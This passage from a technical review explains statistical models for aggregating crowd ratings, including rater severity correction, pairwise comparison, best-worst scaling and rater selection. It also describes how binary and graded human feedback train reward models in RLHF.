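| New model, without item difficulty | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.318 |
| New model, with item difficulty | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.413 |

On the first set, the new model's squared error was about 6% lower than the mean's, and its correlation was almost the same. On the second set, it did better than the mean only when it also estimated how difficult each item was. The Dawid-Skene model had the highest correlation on the second set, where raters gave an average of 120 ratings each and the three grades required only six error rates per rater.

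The mean is a much stronger baseline than the majority vote, which had a squared error about 24% higher on the first set. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their methods with the mean, so their large gains on search results don't show how much a model improves on simple averaging.

Models help more when many raters are careless. Lakshminarayanan and Teh added up to nine random ratings per item to the first set. The mean, median and majority vote became much less accurate, while their model lost little accuracy. A researcher who has already screened out careless workers can expect a smaller benefit.

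### Raters with their own thresholds

The graded-response model lets each rater have different thresholds. For each cutoff on the scale,

P(rating above the cutoff) = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (true value − threshold)))

The slope measures how consistently the rater separates items on either side of the threshold. With thresholds at 1, 2 and 3 and a slope of 2, the formula gives an eye with a true value of 1.5 a 73% chance of an abnormal grade and a 46% chance of "mild". These probabilities are almost the same as in the earlier example with normally distributed impressions. For four grades, the model needs four numbers per rater (three thresholds and a slope), compared with 12 in the Dawid-Skene model.

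A graded model can predict ratings less well if it has too many parameters for each rater. In *Using Item Response Theory to Aggregate Music Annotation Results of Multiple Annotators*, Nakano and Goto (2024) had ten music experts rate 140 sung performances on a seven-point scale for six qualities, such as pitch and rhythm. They compared models by how well each predicted ratings left out of the analysis. The best model for all six qualities had three parameters per rater: a starting point for the scale, a single distance between neighbouring thresholds and a slope. On four of the six qualities, the full graded-response model, with seven parameters per rater, predicted ratings less well than a model with the same thresholds and slope for every rater.

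The researchers also tested binary judgements of whether labels such as "pop" applied to a song, with three experts per song. Giving each expert a separate threshold improved predictions in 109 of 162 comparisons with a shared threshold. When they added a separate slope for each expert, the model predicted less well than the simplest model in 109 of 162 comparisons. With so few ratings, estimating more parameters for each rater can make predictions worse. These tests had no reference standard, so they show which model best predicted the experts' ratings, not which gave the most accurate scores.

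### Correcting for a harsh rater

Rater severity matters most when different raters score different items. Suppose three raters score recordings of speech from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), with two raters per recording:

| Recording | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Plain mean | C's score plus 1.5 | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 4.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.5 | – | 2.5 |
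| 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 3 | – | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 6 | – | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The first step is to compare raters on the recordings they share. A and B have the same average on recordings 1 and 2. C scored 2 points lower than A on recording 3 and 1 point lower on recording 5. C also scored 1 point lower than B on recording 4 and 2 points lower on recording 6. C is therefore 1.5 points harsher on average than either A or B.

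The second step is to add 1.5 to each of C's scores and recalculate the means. Recording 6 overtakes recording 1 as the best, and recordings 4 and 5 are no longer tied with recording 2. If all three raters had scored every recording, C's severity would have lowered every mean by the same amount, so the correction would not have changed the ranking. The correction is possible only because C rated some of the same recordings as A and B.

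Simple subtraction assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, and it can give impossible scores, such as 5.5 out of 5. The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by working with the odds of each grade compared with the one below it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this model for ratings of summaries. Leaving out a term for which quality of the summary the rater is judging, the formula is

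log(P(higher grade) / P(lower grade)) = quality of the item − severity of the rater − threshold between the two grades

Suppose an item has a quality of 1 and the threshold between two adjacent grades is 0.5. If raters choose only between those two grades, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 62% chance of choosing the higher one, and a rater with a severity of 1 has a 38% chance. Researchers estimate all the qualities, severities and thresholds together. The model has only one severity per rater, however many grades the scale has.

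The meaning of "severe" depends on the question. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate speech, where a severe rater has a high threshold for calling a comment hateful. Such a rater labels fewer comments as hateful and may look lenient to anyone who expects strict moderation.

The basic model corrects only for constant severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that it assumes all raters are competent, even though some pass more students than others. To account for a rater who gives random scores, the model therefore needs a second parameter, such as the slope in the graded-response model. Raters may also become stricter or more lenient as they work, or judge an item against the one before it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual models ignore such changes. If workers see items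 in random order, gradual shifts in severity are less likely to favour particular items, but they still add noise.

### Errors that only known answers reveal

Comparing raters with each other showed that C was harsher than A and B, but not whose standard was right. C's might match the experts', with A and B both 1.5 points too lenient. In that case, the ranking would be the same, but every corrected score would be 1.5 points too high.

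The many-facet Rasch formula has the same limitation. If every item's quality and every rater's severity rise by 1, the differences between them and the probability of every rating stay the same. Researchers usually resolve this by fixing the average severity at zero, which assumes that the crowd is neither harsh nor lenient on average.

The model also can't detect errors that raters share on particular items, such as overrating eyes with dust spots. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that the assumption of independent errors essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention rather than biases related to the content. Clear rules for classifying items make that assumption more plausible.

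In the price data from the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the 155 students tended to guess too low. The majority vote put 67.5% of products in the wrong price band, and every model got at least 65% wrong. Better estimates of which students were more consistent could not reveal that nearly all of them had erred in the same direction.

The 2017 retinal study had a similar problem with its 20 hardest photographs, on which no more than 8.3% of ratings were correct. Most of these eyes had no significant diabetic disease, but workers had mistaken other unusual features for it, such as scars or moles at the back of the eye. Positive weights can't produce an answer that nobody gave, and they rarely select one that only one or two workers gave. Brady and colleagues needed expert grades to identify these errors.

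Known-answer items can measure both individual and shared errors, but they have to be hard to recognise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends items with sufficiently certain answers and the same format as the rest, because raters who spot the test items could save their effort for those. Choosing only obvious cases would make the answers certain but hide the errors raters make on borderline ones.

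Checking individual raters takes many items with known answers. If a rater is right about 80% of 20 such items, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%. Measuring a shift shared by the whole crowd is easier because everyone's ratings contribute. Suppose the crowd's mean grade is too high by 0.7 on average, and this gap varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 photographs whose correct grades are known, researchers can estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.1.

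When the gap differs between grades, as in the 2014 retinal experiment, each grade needs its own correction. At 25 photographs per grade, a four-grade scale would require 100 photographs with known grades. For a binary judgement, researchers can often set the vote-share cutoff using a smaller set of photographs of eyes known to be healthy or diseased.

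## Changing the rating task to get better severity scores

Statistical models can correct errors only after raters have answered, but researchers can also change the task so that raters make fewer errors. They can ask which of two items is more severe, show examples beside the scale, change the number of steps on the scale, ask raters how sure they are, or train and select raters. Comparing items removes the effect of differences in strictness between raters, but it gives better severity scores than direct rating only if people are clearly less noisy when they compare.

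### Comparing two items

A rater who sees two retinal photographs can simply say which eye is more diseased. Strict and lenient raters can agree on this, because a rater's strictness affects both eyes equally. Researchers then fit a scale to the answers, often with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A is judged more severe than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(severity of A − severity of B))

In the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose A over B as more severe 73% of the time, A is 1 unit more severe than B. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, A is 2 units above C, and the model predicts that raters will choose A over C 88% of the time. The Thurstone model works the same way but uses the normal distribution. Both models estimate only differences in severity, so researchers need some items with known grades to find where "normal" ends and "mild" begins.

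People may make fewer errors when comparing two items than when scoring each one, if they judge the difference directly. The argument that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons is that two scores show which item is higher, and a result computed from data can't contain more information than the data. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this assumes people compare two items by scoring each and subtracting.

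The researchers tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to score 10 to 25 items or to compare them in pairs. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had scored higher.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scores are turned into comparisons | Implied change in noise |
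|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | −39% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | −34% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | −20% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | −15% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | −12% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | – |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | – |

The last two tasks had no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed noise and equal differences between all pairs in a task.

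Workers also finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took. But if each item appeared in only one pair, the comparison version needed half as many answers, so the time per answer was about the same.

### When comparison wins

Shah and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as researchers collect more answers. The better method therefore depends only on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items differ, not on the number of items or answers.

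Their proof doesn't establish exactly how noisy scores must be before comparison becomes the better method. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula that guarantees comparison is better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons. It guarantees scoring is better only if scores have less than about a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Nearly all real tasks fall between these limits.

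A standard large-sample approximation gives a more useful rule. With n answers about d items, and pairs chosen at random,

error variance from scores = d × s² / n

error variance from comparisons ≈ d × c² / (2 × J × n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in a score, and c is the standard deviation of the noise in a judged difference. J is the information in a yes-or-no answer as a fraction of the information in a mark on a line. As before, J is 0.64 for the closest decisions and much lower for obvious ones. The 2 appears because each comparison provides information about two items.

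Comparison is better than scoring if c² is less than 2 × J × s². If people compare two items by forming a separate impression of each, and each impression is as noisy as a score, c² is 2 × s² and scoring is better, even for pairs of almost equal severity. Comparison is better only if it makes each impression at least 20% less noisy. In the table, only the circles and piano notes clearly meet that condition.

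However, the table probably understates the advantage of comparison. Each computed comparison used two scores from the same worker, so that worker's strictness cancelled out. When researchers average scores from different workers, differences in strictness add noise to the scores but not to comparisons.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well the combined answers ranked the items.

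| Task | Tau from comparisons | Tau from scores | Squared error from comparisons | Squared error from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.277 | 0.129 | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distances | 0.547 | 0.085 | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Piano notes | 0.513 | 0.304 | 0.444 | 0.508 |

Comparisons produced better rankings in all three tasks, but a clearly lower squared error only for distances. The distance result is doubtful. If one worker's scores put 20% of pairs in the wrong order, tau should be about 0.6, and combining five workers should raise it, yet the reported tau is 0.085. The 2014 version gives an error rate of 46% instead of 20%, which would correspond to a tau of 0.08. Both versions report the same combined results, so the large advantage for distances may depend on figures that the researchers later revised.

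*Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts* reports that online raters who compared texts by language learners were almost as reliable as linguists, and that their results were almost as valid. This makes comparison a practical way to use a crowd, but the study doesn't show that comparing was better than scoring, because it had no group of raters who scored the same texts directly.

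### Choosing pairs and avoiding position bias

The choice of pairs affects the accuracy of the fitted scale. If 100 photographs are arranged in a line and raters compare each one only with its neighbours, the estimated difference between the first and last is the sum of 99 smaller differences, each with its own error. Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error of such a chain grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, whereas with randomly chosen pairs it grows with the square. In their experiments on circles, ages and distances, chains generally did worst and comparing all possible pairs did best.

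Random pairing is also inefficient, because the items in many pairs will differ so much in severity that everyone gives the same answer. Researchers can get a rough ranking first and then mostly pair items of similar severity, while keeping some comparisons between distant items so that scores stay comparable across the whole scale.

Comparisons also have biases. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, note that an item's position on the screen and irrelevant features such as background design can affect whether raters choose it. A model that gives each worker a single accuracy treats someone who favours the left-hand item as if they were guessing, and so loses any real information in their answers.

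Bugakova and colleagues instead estimate how often irrelevant features determine a worker's answer, and which features matter to that worker. They report more accurate rankings than earlier models. Researchers can also randomise which item appears on the left, so that position doesn't favour any particular item, although position still adds some noise.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, raters see a small set of items, usually four, and choose the most and least severe. If a rater sees A, B, C and D and picks A as most severe and D as least, this orders five of the six pairs, all except B and C. A simple score for an item is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as most severe, minus the share in which they chose it as least severe. An item that appears ten times and is chosen as most severe six times and least severe once scores 0.5.

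The five comparisons give less information than five separate ones would, because they come from only two choices. Under a standard choice model (the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two items), one best-worst answer about four equally severe items contains as much information as 2.8 separate comparisons. Best-worst scaling is therefore more efficient than comparing pairs if raters take less than 2.8 times as long on a set of four as on a pair, and judge the set with no more noise.

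Ratings will probably get noisier as sets get larger. Shah and colleagues analysed the related task of picking only the top item from a set, and found that set size changes the error by a constant factor but doesn't affect how fast the error falls as answers accumulate. They also cite advice from psychology against asking people to compare more than seven items at once.

Best-worst scaling beats a rating scale only under the same kind of condition as paired comparison. It removes differences in strictness between raters, but it doesn't record how far apart the items are. A rater picks the most and least severe of four eyes in the same way whether they range from mild to severe or are nearly identical.

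### Anchors and the number of steps

A listener rating one voice on a scale has to compare it with a remembered idea of what "moderately hoarse" sounds like. That idea differs between listeners and can shift as a person listens. An anchor, which is an example with a known position on the scale, gives all listeners the same standard.

Anchors work best when they resemble the item being judged. Kreiman and colleagues (2007) found that matching comparison voices to the voice being rated doubled the chance that two listeners would agree exactly. Much of the disagreement between listeners therefore came from the task rather than an inability to hear the voices properly.

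A wrongly labelled anchor shifts all raters' grades in the same direction. For example, if researchers label a severe anchor "moderate", raters will give lower grades than they should. Extra examples don't always help either, as Brady and colleagues found when they changed the examples in their retinal task.

Researchers can also turn a graded scale into comparisons with anchors. Suppose they have three photographs that lie on the boundaries between normal, mild, moderate and severe. A rater first says whether a new eye is worse than the middle photograph. If it is, the rater compares it with the more severe photograph, and otherwise with the milder one. These two yes-or-no answers place the eye in one of four grades, and every rater uses the same boundaries.

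Kreiman and colleagues also found that listeners agreed better on continuous scales than on six-point ones. A scale with fewer steps loses some information because raters have to round their impressions. Rounding to steps of width w adds a variance of about w²/12, except near the ends of the scale.

A rating scale with several steps loses little reliability compared with a continuous line. If true severities are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and raters' impressions vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.8, a single mark on a continuous line would have an ICC of about 0.68, a rating on a six-step scale 0.66 and a rating on a four-step scale 0.65. Averaging a few more ratings would easily make up the difference.

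Part of the advantage Kreiman and colleagues found may therefore depend on how they counted agreement. Two listeners with almost the same impression will choose different steps if a boundary falls between their impressions, but their marks on a line will be close together. Adding steps can also lower the percentage of exactly correct answers, as it did in the 2014 retinal experiment, while making the average slightly more precise.

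### Asking how sure raters are

Raters can give a yes-or-no answer and then say whether they are sure. This produces four ordered answers, from "no, sure" to "yes, sure", as in the trachoma study. The four answers recover some of the information that a yes-or-no answer alone loses about items far from the threshold.

Suppose raters say they are sure whenever their impression is more than one standard deviation from the threshold. The table compares the information in such an answer with that in a mark on a line:

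| Distance from the threshold, in standard deviations | Plain vote | Vote with confidence | Plain votes needed to match 10 marks | Votes with confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 88% | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 13% | 46% | 76 | 22 |

Confidence therefore helps most with obvious cases, where nearly everyone gives the same yes-or-no answer. The calculation assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "sure". If a rater is always sure, their confidence adds no information to their yes-or-no answers. If researchers give confident answers extra weight, overconfident raters will have too much influence.

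Confidence also measures severity only when more severe cases are more obvious, so a mild but unmistakable case would get too high a grade.

### Training and feedback

Anchors and clearer questions help raters understand the task, and feedback can show them what they have misunderstood. McNeil and colleagues tested feedback with raters who outlined diseased skin in photographs. All raters first practised on eight images with written descriptions and saw the expert's outline after each attempt. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive feedback on one image in four or one in 14.

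| Crowd | Overlap with the expert's outline (1 is perfect) | Error in the percentage of skin marked |
|---|---|---|
| 17 raters, feedback on 1 image in 4 | 0.8 | 9 points |
| 17 raters, feedback on 1 image in 14 | 0.7 | 11 points |
| 32 to 35 raters, feedback on 1 image in 14 | 0.7 | 11 points |
| Best 5 raters per image, feedback on 1 image in 14 | 0.8 | 9 points |

Doubling the size of the crowd did not make up for less feedback, perhaps because many raters misunderstood the task in the same way.

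However, McNeil and colleagues found no significant improvement as raters saw more images and feedback. The benefit may have come from a quick correction at the start, or from raters taking more care when they expected frequent checks. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also tested outlining rather than severity grading, where feedback might have a different effect because raters have to learn several boundaries.

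Giving raters feedback requires expert outlines. A rater who outlined 200 images would see about 50 expert outlines with frequent feedback and about 14 with infrequent feedback. Selecting the best five raters achieved similar accuracy with fewer expert outlines, but discarded most of the crowd's work.

### Selecting consistent raters

Selecting consistent raters matters more when the crowd is small. Suppose half of all raters have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 grades and the other half have noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean of five randomly chosen raters would have a typical error of 0.50 grades, while the mean of five consistent raters would have an error of 0.22. It would take 25 randomly chosen raters to match those five. With 100 randomly chosen raters, the error would be only 0.11, so there would be less reason to select for consistency.

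Harel and colleagues based their guidelines for choosing raters partly on how consistently each rater scored repeated items. This check takes little work because researchers only have to show some items twice and don't need to know the right answers. With ten repeated items, they can estimate a rater's noise to within about 22%, which is easily enough to distinguish the two types of rater in the example.

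Consistency checks and attention checks do not remove errors that raters share. Someone who mistakes dust spots for disease will probably make the same mistake when the photograph reappears. In *Does the Use of Crowdsourced Listeners Yield Different Speech Intelligibility Results*, online listeners still scored lower than laboratory listeners even after the strictest attention check.

### How to spend 1,000 judgements

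Suppose researchers want to score 100 eyes and can afford 1,000 judgements. The eyes' true severities are spread evenly from 0 to 4, with boundaries between grades at 1, 2 and 3. Raters' impressions have a standard deviation of 0.8 and their errors are independent. The researchers know the boundaries and fit a suitable statistical model, and they choose pairs for comparison at random. The table gives approximate results:

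| Type of judgement | Judgements involving each eye | Typical error in severity, in grades | Eyes wrongly called normal or abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 10 | 0.34 for a mild eye, no useful estimate for a severe one | 6 or 7 |
| Four grades | 10 | 0.31 | 6 |
| Mark on a line | 10 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Comparison, with the same noise in each impression | 20 | 0.43 | Needs reference grades |
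| Comparison, with half the noise | 20 | 0.29 | Needs reference grades |

For detecting disease, binary votes are almost as good as marks on a line. Ten votes per eye is also slightly more than the nine that matched three expert listeners in judging children's /r/ sounds, as McAllister Byun and Campbell report. But the votes give little information about severity. All ten would be "abnormal" 73% of the time for an eye in the middle of the moderate range and 99% of the time for one in the middle of the severe range, so the two eyes would usually get the same score.

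Four grades are a better choice if the researchers also need severity. They barely worsen detection, and their error is only slightly larger than that of marks on a line. The line's small advantage could disappear if raters use it inconsistently.

When pairs are chosen at random, comparisons give less accurate severity scores than marks on a line, even if comparing halves the noise in each impression, because many of the pairs are too easy to be informative. If nearly all the pairs contained items of similar severity, and the comparisons still connected the full set of items well, the error could fall from 0.43 to about 0.32 even if the noise in each impression stayed the same.

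Comparisons do better relative to marks on a line when raters differ in strictness. If strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6 grades, and different raters judge different eyes, the error for marks rises from 0.25 to 0.32. The error for comparisons doesn't change, so well-matched pairs would be about as good as marks, and better if comparing also made people's judgements less noisy.

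An upward shift of 0.7 grades shared by the whole crowd would have a larger effect, raising the error of a mark-based score to 0.74 grades. Comparisons would again be unaffected, but the researchers would need reference grades to place them on the clinical scale, and they could use the same grades to measure the shift in the marks and subtract it.

The 2014 paper by Shah and colleagues recommends trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing, but a small trial would detect only large differences. Researchers would need about 200 answers in each format to distinguish error rates of 20% and 29%, the gap the paper reports for piano notes. That would use 400 of the 1,000 judgements, so such a trial makes more sense for a large project or a task that will be repeated.

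## How binary and graded human feedback train an AI model

Developers of AI models use people's judgements to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people would prefer and then scores answers that nobody has judged yet. In simulations where grades match the share of people who prefer each answer, graded labels train a better reward model than binary labels, but results with real raters' grades are mixed.

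### From comparisons to a trained model

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps:

1. People rank a language model's answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. If several people judged the same answers, researchers combine their judgements.
3. Researchers train a reward model to give any answer a score that reflects these judgements.
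4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, which often include reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

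The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward for an answer in place of the severity of an eye:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

For each pair, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.48 if the model gave the chosen answer a 62% chance, and 1.61 if it gave that answer a 20% chance. The program then changes the reward model slightly to reduce the loss.

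*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from three assumptions: every answer has a fixed true value, each rater's view of it is off by a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. A predicted probability of 62% for answer A therefore means that 62% of people would choose it.

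In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without it, training could push the language model towards answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

new odds of producing A instead of B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

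With β = 1, a reward gap of 1.1 makes the better answer 3 times as likely relative to the worse one, and a gap of 2.9 makes it about 18 times as likely. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but with this penalty the size of the gap also matters.

### Few raters per pair

Medical and speech studies usually collect several ratings of every item. Large RLHF projects typically collect only one rating per comparison, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons had a single rater, so only a small part of it could be used to calculate vote shares. Some public datasets have more raters per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists four for the 10,000 pairs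 in MultiPref and three to five for the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2.

Reward modelling data often contain too few comparisons for researchers to estimate a separate score for each answer. The number of random comparisons needed to score N items separately grows at least as fast as N log N, but reward data often contain only N/2, so each answer appears in one pair and nothing connects that pair to the others. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public "arena" that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model.

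A reward model can combine judgements from different raters even when each pair of answers has only one rater. It scores answers from their features, so a judgement about one pair affects the scores of similar answers. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer with a correct date and one with a wrong date, and a different person judges each pair. If 73% of them choose the correct date, the reward model learns to give a correct date about 1 unit more reward than a wrong one, with a standard error of 0.07.

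Spreading judgements over many pairs can be more efficient than asking several people about each pair. Suppose the share of people who prefer the correct date varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 judgements, the average share has a standard error of 1.4 points if each pair has one rater, and 1.8 points if 250 pairs have four raters each. With four raters per pair, about 1,600 judgements would be needed to match the precision of 1,000 single ones. However, single judgements can't show whether people disagree about a pair.

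Pooling ratings across pairs of responses doesn't remove errors that raters share. If most raters favour confident answers, even wrong ones, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

Having one rater per pair also makes careless raters harder to find. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who occasionally choose between two answers to their own question. Nobody else judges the same pair, and the company can't slip in questions with known answers. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different language models, one known to be better, and modelling each user's choices as

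P(user chooses the better model's answer) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (share of people who prefer it − 1/2)

If 70% of people would prefer the better model's answers, a fully attentive user chooses them 70% of the time, a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses them 60% of the time, and a user who clicks at random chooses them 50% of the time. An algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's estimates each user's attentiveness, and researchers keep only the attentive users' choices. Choices alone can't separate attentiveness from the difference in quality, because a fully attentive user facing a 60% preference and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 facing a 100% preference both choose the better model's answers 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating the difference in quality from a few dozen comparisons by experts. An attentive user with unusual tastes could still look careless.

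### One update to the reward model

A label can be any number z from 0 to 1, where 1 means that A is better and 0 means that B is better. The loss for a pair is then

loss = −z × log(P) − (1 − z) × log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers A. The push on the reward gap (how quickly the loss falls as the gap widens in A's favour) is z − P.

Suppose A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so that P is 62%. Different labels have these effects:

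| Label | Possible source | Push on the gap | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rater prefers A | +0.38 | Never |
| 0.75 | Three of four raters prefer A, or one calls it "slightly better" | +0.13 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | A tie | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | One rater prefers B | −0.62 | Never |

The loss is linear in the label, so averaging the raters' labels before computing the loss gives the same result as averaging the losses. If the model gives A a probability of 0.62, and three raters choose A while one chooses B, the average push towards A is (3 × 0.38 − 0.62) / 4 = 0.13, the same as for a single label of 0.75.

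Taking the majority verdict first would turn the same four votes into a label of 1 and triple the push. Coyne argues that using the majority verdict can be reasonable if the question has a factual answer and disagreement is just error, as in Condorcet's theorem. If researchers want to know what a divided population prefers, the vote share is the better label because the division is part of what they are measuring.

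One binary vote gives the right push on average, but with a lot of noise. If 75% of people prefer A, a randomly chosen rater produces a push of +0.38 three times out of four and −0.62 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.43, more than three times the average push. A rater who always gave the correct vote share as a grade would remove this noise completely, which no finite number of binary raters could do.

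### When one grade can replace a crowd

A grade can stand in for a vote share only if the two match on average. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) make this the central assumption of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, requiring the average grade for every pair of answers to equal the share of the population that prefers the first. They call it the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was within a pound of the truth. But a crowd's average can be wrong, as it was when students guessed product prices too low.

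How strongly people prefer A is also different from what share of people prefer it. If everyone finds A slightly better, A gets 100% of the votes but an average grade of only 0.75.

Even when individual impressions vary, ordinary grades tend to understate the vote share. Suppose raters' impressions of the difference between two answers are normally distributed, with an average of one standard deviation in A's favour. Raters say "slightly better" or "slightly worse" if their impression is within one standard deviation of a tie. The four labels are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Then 84% of raters prefer A, but the average grade is 0.79. The learned reward gap would be 1.3 with grades, instead of 1.7 with binary votes.

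In this example, however, the grades are less noisy than the votes, with a variance of 0.076 compared with 0.134. For up to 21 raters, the average grade is typically closer to the true share than the proportion of votes. With more raters, the bias outweighs the reduction in noise. A reward model pools thousands of judgements, so the bias could matter more than the noise, although a bias that only shrinks all the gaps towards zero wouldn't change which answer ranks higher.

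Liu and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by redefining the grades in the instructions to raters. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Raters would then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and those who overestimate how many people share their taste would still give biased grades.

### The learning advantage in theory and simulation

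If the assumption holds, finer grades are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Binary labels that average 0.8 are 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If raters can also declare a tie, scored as 0.5, they could say "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

Liu and colleagues use this idea to prove that graded feedback has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of binary feedback. Rademacher complexity measures how well a type of model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its training data. The proof works because researchers can turn any grade into a binary label by flipping a suitably weighted coin, which adds noise but no information. The proof doesn't show how large the benefit is, and it doesn't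 apply if grades are biased.

To measure the benefit, the researchers took a dataset of about 80,000 pairs and used a large existing reward model to calculate the probability that each answer was better. They treated these probabilities as the truth and generated labels from them with two, three or five levels. They then trained two small language models as reward models, five times for each type of label. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly, both on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench, a public test with different data:

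| Labels | Llama, same data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

The type of label made almost no difference on the same data. But on RewardBench, adding a tie option to the two binary answers raised the score by about 3.5 points, closing two thirds to three quarters of the gap between binary labels and exact probabilities. Going from three levels to five added another 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

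No person graded anything in this experiment. The researchers generated the labels to fit the assumption that raters are unbiased, so the experiment shows what graded feedback could achieve with unbiased raters, but not whether real raters are unbiased.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs at 32,768. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties raised accuracy on the same data by about 0.4 to 1.7 points but had no consistent effect on RewardBench. When every pair was a tie, the reward model learned nothing useful, because it could fit the data perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

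Developers have often discarded this kind of information. Liu and colleagues report that Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3 but merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. The discarded share may grow as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. It reports a sharp rise over that period in the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about, because both answers were increasingly good.

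### Fixed numbers for each strength

Before researchers tried to learn what each grade means, they assigned numbers to the grades by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three such methods. The developers of Llama 2 required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences by subtracting a margin from the gap before calculating the loss. The creators of HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by a weight. Apple's researchers used soft labels, which are fractions like the 0.75 above. With a current reward gap of 0.5, the methods push the gap as follows:

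| Method | Values for "significantly" and "slightly" better | Push for "significantly better" | Push for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 1 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 3 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Weight | 3 and 1 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Soft label | 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

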